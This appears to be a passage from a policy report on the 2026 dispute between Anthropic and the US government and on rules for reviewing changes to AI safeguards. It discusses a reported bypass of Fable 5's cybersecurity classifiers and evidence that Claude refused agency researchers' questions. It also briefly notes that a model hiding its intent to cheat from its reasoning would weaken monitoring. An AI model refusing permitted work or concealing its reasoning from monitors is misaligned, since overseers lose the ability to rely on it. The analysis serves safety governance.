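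Suppose a model picks the wrong target 1% of the time, and a soldier who must confirm each strike catches 80% of those errors. Of 1,000 proposed strikes, 10 would have the wrong target, and two of those would go ahead. Without the soldier, all 10 of these irreversible strikes would go ahead.

The best reply is that the department can run its own tests of the weapon. Its directive on autonomous weapons already calls for rigorous testing under realistic conditions. Although Anthropic knows the model, the department knows the weapon, the battlefield and the alternative, which may be an exhausted soldier who makes more mistakes than the software. Whether a model is reliable enough depends on how it compares with that alternative.

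Joint tests could have largely settled the question. Amodei says Anthropic offered to work with the department on reliability and the department did not accept. Neither side appears to have published test results on Claude in such a weapon, so their public dispute about reliability did not draw on measurements.

The argument also covers only the limit on fully autonomous weapons, and only for now, since Amodei accepts that such weapons may one day be critical to national defence. His objection to mass surveillance is about democratic values, and it would become stronger if the models worked better.

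### Whether a supplier should set military policy

The department's political argument starts from the fact that elected officials, unlike Anthropic, answer to voters for military policy. If every supplier attached its own conditions, commanders would have to plan around many private rules, any of which might change with the next version of a model. A soldier might learn of a restriction only when the software blocked a request. Even people who like Anthropic's two limits might object to another company's, such as a ban on work in defence of an ally that the company's owner dislikes.

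Michael made a version of this argument on CNBC in November. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reposts an account of the interview, he said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, although weapons developers are part of the department's supply chain. Those restrictions would go well beyond the two Amodei describes. The contract is not public, so it is hard to tell who is right.

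Amodei agrees that military decisions belong to the department, not private companies. He claims the narrower right to decide what Anthropic sells. A supplier that declines a job does not stop the government from doing it, because the government can hire someone else. Amodei acknowledged that the department was entitled to choose another supplier and offered to help with the transition.

The political argument is therefore a strong reason to end a contract but a weak one to punish the company. Ending Anthropic's own contract would still leave Claude in products that contractors sell to the department, which is a practical reason to issue an exclusion order as well. That reason does not explain why Hegseth also tried to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

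The government later retreated from that ban. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts. Government lawyers said in court that contractors could keep using Claude in work for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

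### Two statutes, two courts

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, which sent the dispute to two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocks the designation for the time being | 8 April: leaves the designation in force |
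| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she wrote that an "empty invocation of national security" does not entitle the government to retaliate against critics. She also noted that the department had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a risk. She called the record behind the government's actions "slim" at the start of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

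The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". That law covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product so that it fails to perform its function. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and on the department's fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

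The evidence had weaknesses. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains each new version, since the department cannot use an old one forever.

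The ruling also reduces the review that an exclusion needs. The majority held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without investigating every use of Claude by every contractor. Anthropic complained that it had received no advance notice. It told the court that it did not receive the 3 March determination until 19 March (Anthropic, 2026). The judges considered any error harmless because Anthropic had responded afterwards and Hegseth had denied reconsideration in June.

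Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that the contractor that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her warning is somewhat persuasive, because almost any safeguard a supplier controls can make a product refuse a task.

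On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction. The exclusion stands until a court decides otherwise.

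### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines". Two match Anthropic's limits, and the third excludes high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system. But the contract lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes".

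OpenAI's contract ties many of its limits to existing rules. For example, OpenAI's models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". Since department policy permits some autonomous weapons after a senior review, the clause does not ban all of them. The Decoder wrote that the language left "plenty of wiggle room".

The surveillance terms became stricter within days. On 2 March, OpenAI announced a new clause against deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data that the government buys. That covers the example Amodei had given. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use the service.

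OpenAI also relies heavily on technical control. The models run only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI operates and updates, and OpenAI staff with security clearances help oversee their use. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. That is true of a drone that must work without a connection, but one with a reliable data link could take instructions from a model in a distant data centre, so the filters and staff would still be needed to prevent that use.

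OpenAI also says the contract holds the department to today's laws and policies even if they change. The published text gives the 2023 date of the directive on autonomous weapons, but the clause about human control refers to law and policy without a date. This difference could matter if the department loosens the directive.

OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its safeguards, although Michael's memorandum had counted Anthropic's ability to alter its guardrails as a reason to exclude Anthropic. If the fear is that a supplier could make its software refuse in the middle of an operation, OpenAI can do that too. The department can fairly reply that an unwelcome refusal is less likely from OpenAI, because it agreed to all lawful uses and Anthropic did not. OpenAI opposed the designation and asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company.

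### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against being used for this. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence.

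At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order was an export control, which normally stops a company from sending sensitive goods or technology abroad but can also cover sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of this power against a particular advanced AI model on national security grounds.

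Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it cut off all users, including Americans.

Anthropic objected the same evening. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not detail the security concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. The evidence involved a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said other companies' public models could do the same work without a bypass. It argued that if such a finding justified a recall, no company could release an advanced model, because nobody knows how to build safeguards that block every bypass.

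Anthropic was judging its own product, but it had more evidence than the government had shown. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total helping the company attack the safeguards. None found a bypass that worked across a wide range of harmful requests.

The government's decision to act first and investigate afterwards was defensible. A technique for getting past a filter can spread within hours, officials may not have known how far this one had spread, and the model behind the filter was unusually dangerous. The government's failure to give Anthropic the details in writing is harder to defend, since the company was best placed to find out how serious the problem was and to fix it.

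The administration may also have had doubts before the launch. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* cites a report that the administration had tried and failed to stop it.

### A stricter filter and the end of the controls

Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a failure. Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, which are filters built from smaller AI systems. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless. This leaves a safety margin, so a user who gets past the classifiers may still obtain nothing dangerous. Anthropic considers the Amazon finding to be within that margin, and reports that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result.

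Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help. The classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards before and after the change. By Anthropic's account, CAISI agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". That is awkward for the department, because the earlier version was in use when Lutnick signed the letter. It doesn't prove the order was wrong, since strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

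On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

Those users included foreign nationals. The order had restricted who could use the model, but the known repair changed what the model would do for any user. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it was still unclear how Anthropic had addressed the concern about foreign access. Export controls were probably the quickest power available, but they were poorly suited to fixing a faulty filter. A power to suspend one function might have been enough. For instance, Anthropic could have sent all cybersecurity requests to the older model for a few weeks and left everything else running.

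Anthropic acknowledges that the stricter filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained within days that coding was more restricted and that Fable 5 blocked basic biology questions.

### Terms for later releases

When the controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, officials get early access to the model and its safeguards, and can test both before broad release.
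- Anthropic will quickly report significant bypasses and misuse, and share its new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic describes these as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It is unclear which of them, if any, Commerce demanded in return for lifting the controls. None gives the government an explicit right to block a release, but in practice officials who test a model early can object early, and they have shown that they can also shut a model down.

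The government applied similar pressure to OpenAI. In late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, before a wider release in July. An executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary early access, so companies faced requests and orders that followed no settled procedure. Anthropic wants the law to set out a process for the government to block unsafe releases on technical grounds.

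Such a process would need a standard for deciding when a bypass is serious. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have begun to draft one. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. The companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so CAISI or another public body should set the threshold for a recall.

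### How the orders compare

In the February dispute, the US government took two separate actions. It demanded that Anthropic lift the limits and, after Anthropic refused, issued an order to stop using its products. The exclusion belongs in the comparison because it was also an order to stop.

| | Demand for "any lawful use" | Exclusion from military supply | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
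| Technical review beforehand | No published tests of Claude for the disputed uses | Michael's memorandum, without an inquiry into each use | Long tests of the safeguards before launch; no published assessment of the reported bypass |
| How Anthropic could contest it | By refusing | In court, after the decision | By negotiating, after the shutdown |
| Speed of reversal | Anthropic never lifted the limits | Still in force in November, more than eight months later | 18 days |

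None of the three government actions seems to have followed a technical review of the question that mattered most. That question was how often Claude would fail in an autonomous weapon for the demand, how likely Claude was to stop working during an operation for the exclusion, and what an attacker could gain from the bypass for the June order. The government may hold unpublished assessments, but it did not give Anthropic a written one in June, when the company could have used it to fix the fault.

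Users had no formal way to contest any of these decisions.

### Whether an order to stop needs less review

The usual argument is that an order to withdraw a model should need less evidence at the outset than a demand to lift its limits, because officials can restore a model they wrongly withdrew but may be unable to undo harm done while a safeguard was off.

The argument is sound for the first few days, but a shutdown costs more the longer it lasts. Suppose that withdrawing a model costs its users $10 million a day, and that a serious bypass would cause $500 million of damage a day if the model stayed available. If there is a 5% chance that a reported bypass is serious, a shutdown prevents an expected $25 million of damage a day (0.05 × 500), which is more than it costs. If two days of tests reduce that chance to 1%, the shutdown then prevents an expected $5 million a day (0.01 × 500), and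 every further day does more harm than good. An 18-day shutdown would gain $30 million in the first two days (2 × 15) and lose $80 million in the next 16 (16 × 5), for a net loss of $50 million.

The extent of the harm from the June shutdown is unknown, but it went beyond inconvenience. Anthropic described Fable 5 as part of a commercial service with hundreds of millions of users. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to find every internal tool that called the models, including tools that did so automatically, and to check whether a replacement needed its own validation. Each of those businesses had to change its deployment plan at short notice, perhaps without the review it would normally require. The order also removed a protection from organisations that used Mythos 5 to find and repair weaknesses in their software.

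A stop can also do less good than it appears to. If weaker models could do the same work, as Anthropic claims, an attacker could have switched to one of them on 12 June. Honest users lost access to the withdrawn models whether or not attackers could switch.

The exclusion from military supply is a harder case for the argument, because it has lasted for months even though Hegseth could have withdrawn it on any day. The June controls ended quickly because Commerce and Anthropic both wanted a solution and had a specific fault to repair. In the military dispute, the department wanted Anthropic to reverse its refusal. When an official uses a stop order to press for the removal of a safeguard, that order deserves the same scrutiny as a direct order to remove it.

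Delay in loosening a limit can also lead to deaths in war, which would justify a quick decision if the limit were blocking an urgent operation. But Amodei wrote in February that, to Anthropic's knowledge, neither limit had held up the military's use of Claude. The department has not published a counterexample for either limit. A few weeks of joint tests would probably have done the department little harm.

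Officials should be able to order a stop on incomplete evidence, as long as they give the company that evidence immediately and the order expires unless specialists confirm the danger. A week would have been a reasonable limit in June, because CAISI already knew the safeguards and could test in days whether weaker models could do the same thing. An order to remove a safeguard should wait for the tests, unless officials can identify the harm that waiting would cause.

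## Rules that decide which changes need a new review

An organisation that cannot fully review every change to a working system needs a rule to identify changes that could undermine the case for safety. Someone has to apply that rule before anyone has studied the change closely. The rule determines whether a change requires approval, unlike a waiver, which lifts a requirement that already applies.

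US nuclear law gives plant operators a list of tests for deciding which of their own changes need a new review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical AI before the manufacturer makes them. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment when an unplanned change affects a high-risk system's compliance or alters its purpose.

### Eight tests for a nuclear plant

A US nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, its procedures and the accidents it must withstand. Operators often modify their plants, for example by replacing pumps or rewriting instructions. Section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59) sets out when they need approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before making a change.

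eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* covers procedures and evaluations as well as equipment. It defines a change as an addition, modification or removal that affects a function in the plant's design, the way staff perform or control that function, or an evaluation showing that the function works. The procedures covered include the actions that the safety analysis assumes operators will take, and how fast. If the analysis assumes that a technician will close a valve within ten minutes, moving that technician to a building 15 minutes away is a change, even if the valve stays the same.

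A change to the technical specifications, which are the operating limits in the licence, always needs the NRC's approval. For other changes, the operator must obtain a licence amendment if the change would do any of the following:

1. make an accident in the safety analysis more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
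4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident from any in the analysis;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any in the analysis;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material, such as the metal casing around the fuel;
8. depart from the method of evaluation that the safety analysis uses.

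The operator applies these tests itself. If it concludes that a change needs no licence amendment, it must write down why. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends and records of changes to procedures for five years. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a short description of each change and a summary of the evaluation. The NRC may learn of a misjudged change up to two years late, but it will have a written argument to check. The public memorandum on the Department of War's Barrier Removal Board does not require a written argument.

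Under the tests, the operator cannot offset one risk against another. A change that makes fires rarer but floods more frequent still needs approval if the increase in floods is more than minimal. Savings in time or money do not count at this stage. If the operator thinks the change is worthwhile anyway, it must make that case to the NRC.

The last test prevents an operator from getting a better result by switching to a more forgiving calculation. The operator may adjust its existing method if the results are conservative or essentially the same, or adopt another method that the NRC has approved for that use. AI companies have no comparable restriction. Anthropic, for example, could redefine the capability threshold that helps determine when outsiders must review its reports.

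The word "minimal" dates from a 1999 reform. Until then, operators needed approval for any change that raised an "unreviewed safety question". NRC staff proposed deleting that term and allowing minimal increases (NRC, 1999). A rule against any increase would send many trivial changes to the regulator.

Small increases can still add up, because the operator compares each new change with a safety analysis that already includes its earlier ones. This is partly sensible, since an engineer has to consider the plant as it is now. At Uber, such a comparison would have made anyone weakening a second safeguard take account of the first. But each increase in risk also raises the baseline for the next comparison. The regulation does not define "minimal" in numbers. If an operator counted any increase of up to 5% as minimal, ten changes could each be evaluated correctly and together raise the same risk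 by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

Part 53, a newer set of rules for commercial reactors of any type, has a more direct test. According to the copy of the code on CustomsMobile, a change made without prior approval must not cause "more than a minimal decrease in defense in depth" or move equipment out of the safety-related category. An engineer who wants to remove a backup therefore has to consider what the remaining layers can do without it, as well as how often the backup would have been needed.

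### The revision the NRC proposed in 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations. The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would keep the eight tests but make two easier to pass with calculations and relax a third.

Operators could use a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident, to show that a change would raise the likelihood of accidents or malfunctions only minimally, if at all. The usual measures are how often the reactor core would be damaged and how often a large amount of radioactivity would escape early. The NRC must have accepted the model in an earlier application, and the model must fully cover the change. The change must also maintain defence in depth and safety margins. Operators could still rely on engineering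 judgement instead.

A model of this kind can show how layers work together, but the condition about defence in depth is still necessary. A layer can look redundant when it isn't, because the model leaves out a way the other layers can fail at the same time.

The proposal would also let an operator adopt a new method without prior approval if the NRC had approved the operator's programme for checking that method against evidence and measuring its uncertainty. The NRC would then review the process for judging models instead of each model. The agency argues that this would help new types of reactor, which have little operating data at first and would otherwise need repeated full reviews as their operators learn more.

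Reviewing a process once saves work, but mistakes in that review affect every later decision, so it needs good reviewers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is losing such reviewers. In FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*, NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell describes those who have left as "the very senior, most experienced folks". The White House's budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees.

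None of this had changed the tests by the autumn. The public could comment on the July proposal until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). In October, the NRC called a different rule, on reusing data from government reactor projects, the first major change to its reactor regulations since the president's order. It appears not to have issued a final version of the July proposal by late November.

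### Medical AI: approving a change in advance

Manufacturers of medical AI often know they will want to retrain a product. Under the FDA's ordinary rules, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness needs a new submission. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer describe certain changes in its original application, so that the FDA can authorise them together with the device.

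In its early form, as Ferrario and Hatherley describe it, the plan specified the expected changes and a protocol for making them. The manufacturer also had to monitor the device's performance in real use. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 sets out three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes the criteria an update has to meet.
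- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Suppose a tool detects bleeding in brain scans. Its plan allows retraining on scans from additional hospitals, provided the new version still detects at least 95% of bleeds and correctly clears at least 90% of healthy scans. If a retrained version scores 96% and 91%, the manufacturer can document the results and release it without asking the FDA again. If it detects only 94% of bleeds, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

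Training the tool to also detect tumours falls outside the plan, however accurate the new version is, because the FDA never assessed that use. The manufacturer then has to follow the ordinary rules and will probably need a new submission. It also generally needs the FDA's approval to change the plan itself, so it cannot lower the 95% limit after a disappointing test without that approval.

Operators can use the nuclear tests to classify a change that nobody foresaw, but they have to judge the risk themselves. A plan leaves less to the manufacturer's judgement when it most wants to release an update, because the FDA has already seen the limits. However, the plan covers only changes the manufacturer could describe in advance, so it suits routine retraining much better than an unexpected request to drop a safeguard.

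### The EU AI Act: substantial modification

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems. A provider is usually the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Before release, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data, documentation, accuracy, security and human oversight.

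Under the EU AI Act, a change to a high-risk system after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer continues to use it. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider performs this assessment itself, so the company that wants the change is often the one that reviews it.

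If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment do not count as substantial. This resembles the FDA's plan, except that the FDA reviews the plan, while a European provider may be the only one to have checked its own.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes how hard it can be to decide whether a changed system is still the same system. A hospital uses an AI system to rank emergency patients as high or low priority. After an outbreak of a respiratory disease among older people, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce age bias, and adds explanations of what would have led to a different result. Hospital engineers make further changes through an interface the provider does not directly oversee. Accuracy stays stable,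 so the provider insists it is the same system. Many clinicians disagree, partly because the explanations have become useless in conversations with patients' families.

By Ferrario's criteria, a changed system is still the same system only if the provider defined the changes in advance and the system still meets its overall standard. Stable accuracy is not enough, because the assessment also covered other qualities, such as fairness and transparency. His argument is philosophical, and a regulator could reach a different conclusion about the same facts.

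The hospital engineers' changes could also change who is responsible. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the engineers' work counted as a substantial modification, the hospital would have to assess a tool it had bought from someone else, perhaps without access to the training data.

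These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reports that amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage. The later one applies to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, which can include medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers therefore have some reason to finish major changes before the date and to avoid them afterwards, even if the design is outdated.

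Many changes will never reach the threshold for a new review. Retraining can improve a system's average accuracy while making it worse for one group of patients, and a new screen layout can change how a doctor reads a warning. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term "update opacity" for the problem of users not understanding why the same input now produces a different output. The information they need may not exist, may be in a document that nobody can open during acute care, or may be too technical. Ferrario and Hatherley propose setting notification thresholds for each group of users, so that people hear about the changes that affect how much they should rely on the system. This usefully supplements an approval rule, because a change too small to need a regulator's review can still mislead a doctor.

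### Changes designed to stay below the threshold

A company that knows where the threshold lies can choose a change that falls just short of it. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) call conduct "avoision" when it complies with the letter of a law but defeats its intent. They cite estimates that compliance with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, while penalties can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide revenue. Breaking the law and falling into a heavily regulated category are therefore both expensive. Their examples for the AI Act are mostly predictions, because firms were still working out how to respond to it.

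They do have precedents from other fields. In their account, Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck under US environmental rules. To avoid a tax on imported trucks, the company imported the cars as passenger vehicles and then removed the rear seats, which made them trucks again.

Yew and colleagues describe a similar tactic, in which a company adds a "human veneer", a person who nominally decides based on the AI's advice, so that it can argue the product is not an AI system under the Act at all. Because people tend to rely too much on such advice, the person may add little protection.

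A company can also stay below a threshold by changing the prompt instead of the model. Suppose it wants its health chatbot to discuss drug doses more freely. It can retrain the model, which produces a new version and a record of the training, or add two sentences to the system prompt. Patients may notice no difference, but a manager is much more likely to treat retraining as a modification. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models set a threshold based on training compute, which editing a prompt does not use. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

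The objection is weaker for high-risk systems because the definition of substantial modification does not depend on computing power, so a two-sentence edit that undermines human oversight can qualify. However, the provider decides whether the edit affects compliance, and nobody else may know about it. One remedy, based on the nuclear rule, is to require providers to record why each change to a safeguard did *not* need a new assessment. An auditor could then look for bad reasons as well as missing assessments. A series of small edits with the same purpose should also count as one change.

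### Removing the nurse from a triage tool

A hypothetical example shows how differently the three rules can work. An AI tool gives emergency patients high or low priority, and a nurse checks each decision. The department sees 200 patients a day, 20 of them urgent. Each day the tool wrongly gives one urgent patient low priority. The nurse catches 80% of these errors, so on average one urgent patient stays at low priority every five days.

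Each confirmation takes two minutes, and dropping the step would save 400 minutes (nearly seven hours) of nursing time a day. The hospital has a serious reason to want this change, since nurses could spend that time treating people. But without confirmation, the hospital would miss one urgent patient every day, five times as many as with it.

Under the nuclear tests, dropping the nurse's confirmation counts as a change to a procedure if the safety analysis assumes that the nurse will confirm. A fivefold increase in missed patients is more than minimal, so the hospital would need approval first. It could cite the time saved as a reason for the regulator to agree. The tests are much less useful if the analysis never mentioned the nurse, because they apply to the system and procedures as the analysis describes them.

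Under the FDA's rules, a plan for retraining the tool would not cover removing the nurse, because that turns a product that advises staff into one that decides for them. The FDA expects planned changes to keep a device within its intended use, so the manufacturer would probably need a new submission.

The result may be different if the hospital makes the change, because the FDA mainly regulates manufacturers. A hospital that only tells its nurses to stop confirming may not have to ask the agency. Yew and colleagues cite an argument that a company can sometimes avoid device regulation by having a medical professional review the output. If the triage tool was exempt for this reason, removing the nurse would also remove the basis for the exemption.

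Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, an unplanned removal would probably be a substantial modification, because human oversight is one of the Act's requirements. A hospital that made the change itself could take on the provider's duties. But the Act does not require a person to approve every output. The provider could argue that one nurse who watches all the decisions on a screen and can intervene is enough. That might be true with 200 patients a day if the screen highlights doubtful cases, or the nurse might provide oversight in name only, and only a test with real staff would show which.

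The provider could also have planned the removal in its initial assessment, to take effect, for example, once the tool had missed fewer than one in 100 urgent patients for six months. This would be reasonable if the assessment included evidence on how the tool performs without a nurse. Otherwise, the provider would have planned the change without assessing it.

| | Nuclear tests | FDA plan | EU AI Act |
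|---|---|---|---|
| Who first judges whether the change needs approval | The operator, in writing | The manufacturer, against limits the FDA has authorised | The provider, or a deployer that makes the change |
| Result if the nurse is removed | Prior approval, if the safety analysis relies on the nurse | Probably a new submission, if the manufacturer makes the change | Probably a new conformity assessment, unless the provider planned the change |
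| Most likely way to miss the danger | The analysis omits the nurse | The hospital changes only its own workflow | The provider assesses its own change too leniently |

Ferrario asks when two copies of a system count as the same, so that evidence about one applies to the other. In his example, a provider has licensed its triage system to 12 healthcare institutions. If one of them removed its human check, good results at the other 11 would no longer be evidence that that institution's patients were safe.

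### Models whose safe limits are less well known

The nuclear tests depend on knowledge that AI developers lack. Nuclear engineers have a list of the accidents a reactor must withstand, estimates of how often they occur, and physical limits for the barriers. AI developers discover many of a general-purpose model's abilities only after training it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a model's behaviour varies with prompts and fine-tuning, and that testers often lack an agreed correct answer to compare it with.

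The test about new types of accident would be especially hard to apply. An engineer who connects a model to customers' email accounts cannot rule out a new kind of failure. If the company applies the test strictly, almost every new connection will need approval, but if it counts only failures that someone can already describe, it will miss the unforeseen ones that the test is meant to prevent.

The AI Act's criterion of intended purpose is also much less useful for general-purpose models, because little falls outside their purpose. Ferrario recommends that providers state the purpose more precisely and in a form that others can test, including for generative systems. For example, a provider could replace "helps patients", which is too vague to test, with "answers questions about appointments and refers questions about medicines to a pharmacist", which a reviewer can check when the prompt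 changes.

A change may also come from outside. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications rely on models that another company can update without asking or even telling the application's owner. If this happened at a hospital, nobody there would have proposed the change, so a review that begins with a proposal would never start. The hospital can ask its supplier to keep a fixed version available, or run its own test cases every day and treat an unexpected shift in the results as a change.

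Several parts of the older rules would still work well for general-purpose models because they do not require a known safe limit. A company can count removals and revised procedures as changes, record its reasons for skipping a review, and stop the people who propose a change from replacing the test it has to pass. Reviewers can also approve narrow adjustments in advance. For instance, they could let engineers vary the sensitivity of a biology filter within a set range, as long as the full set of safeguards still passes the same attack tests. That range should be narrower when the reviewers know less about the model.

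Removing a safeguard calls for a stricter rule. Developers may not know how much the removal will increase risk, but they usually know that it will not reduce risk unless the safeguard itself does harm. The person who wants to remove the safeguard should therefore have to show that the increase is small, and if that is uncertain, the change should be reviewed.

### How to reopen a safety case

A safety case, a structured argument of the kind OpenAI has introduced for its models, can help reviewers decide which changes need a new review because it links each safety claim to the reasons for believing it. Lee and colleagues divide a case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. In fields such as aviation and nuclear power, a finished case can remain largely stable until the next design change or certification, but Lee and colleagues argue that an AI system's case needs continual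 updating.

A case for the triage tool might contain three claims:

| Claim | Evidence | After the nurse's removal |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misses no more than 5% of urgent patients | A test on past patients | Still stands |
| Staff catch at least 80% of those errors before the patient waits | A trial with nurses | No longer true |
| Staff correct the remaining errors within 30 minutes | Hospital records | Uncertain, because the nurse may have been the one who noticed them |

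The claim that the tool is safe enough relied on all three claims. Reviewers can leave the first as it is and concentrate on the other two, which is much quicker than starting again. They might propose replacing the nurse with an automatic alarm based on the patient's pulse and blood pressure. They would then have to test the alarm together with the tool, because both might use the same measurements and miss the same patients.

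The procedure for any change to a safeguard could run as follows:

1. The person proposing the change identifies every claim that depends on the safeguard.
2. The existing safeguard stays in place while reviewers examine those claims.
3. Reviewers gather new evidence, testing the remaining safeguards in combination.
4. The person with authority accepts or rejects the residual risk, and the new version of the case records the decision alongside the reviewers' advice.

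If someone has to weaken a safeguard in an emergency, the same examination can follow afterwards.

The method works only if the case lists what each claim depends on, including properties of the model as well as the safeguards around it. Some of these dependencies are easy to miss. For example, OpenAI says that it can monitor a model more effectively if the model reveals in its reasoning that it intends to cheat. If a round of training made the reasoning less revealing, the same monitor would catch less, and the claim about monitoring would need new evidence.

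Lee and colleagues propose software to help with this. One tool would update the case with each new test, another would let a government body or accredited outsider check it, and a registry would store every approved version. The registry would be particularly useful for change control, because an auditor could compare two versions and find any claim that had been removed. California's frontier AI law already requires companies to publish material changes to their safety frameworks, but readers cannot tell from a published rule change whether the evidence for a particular system still holds.

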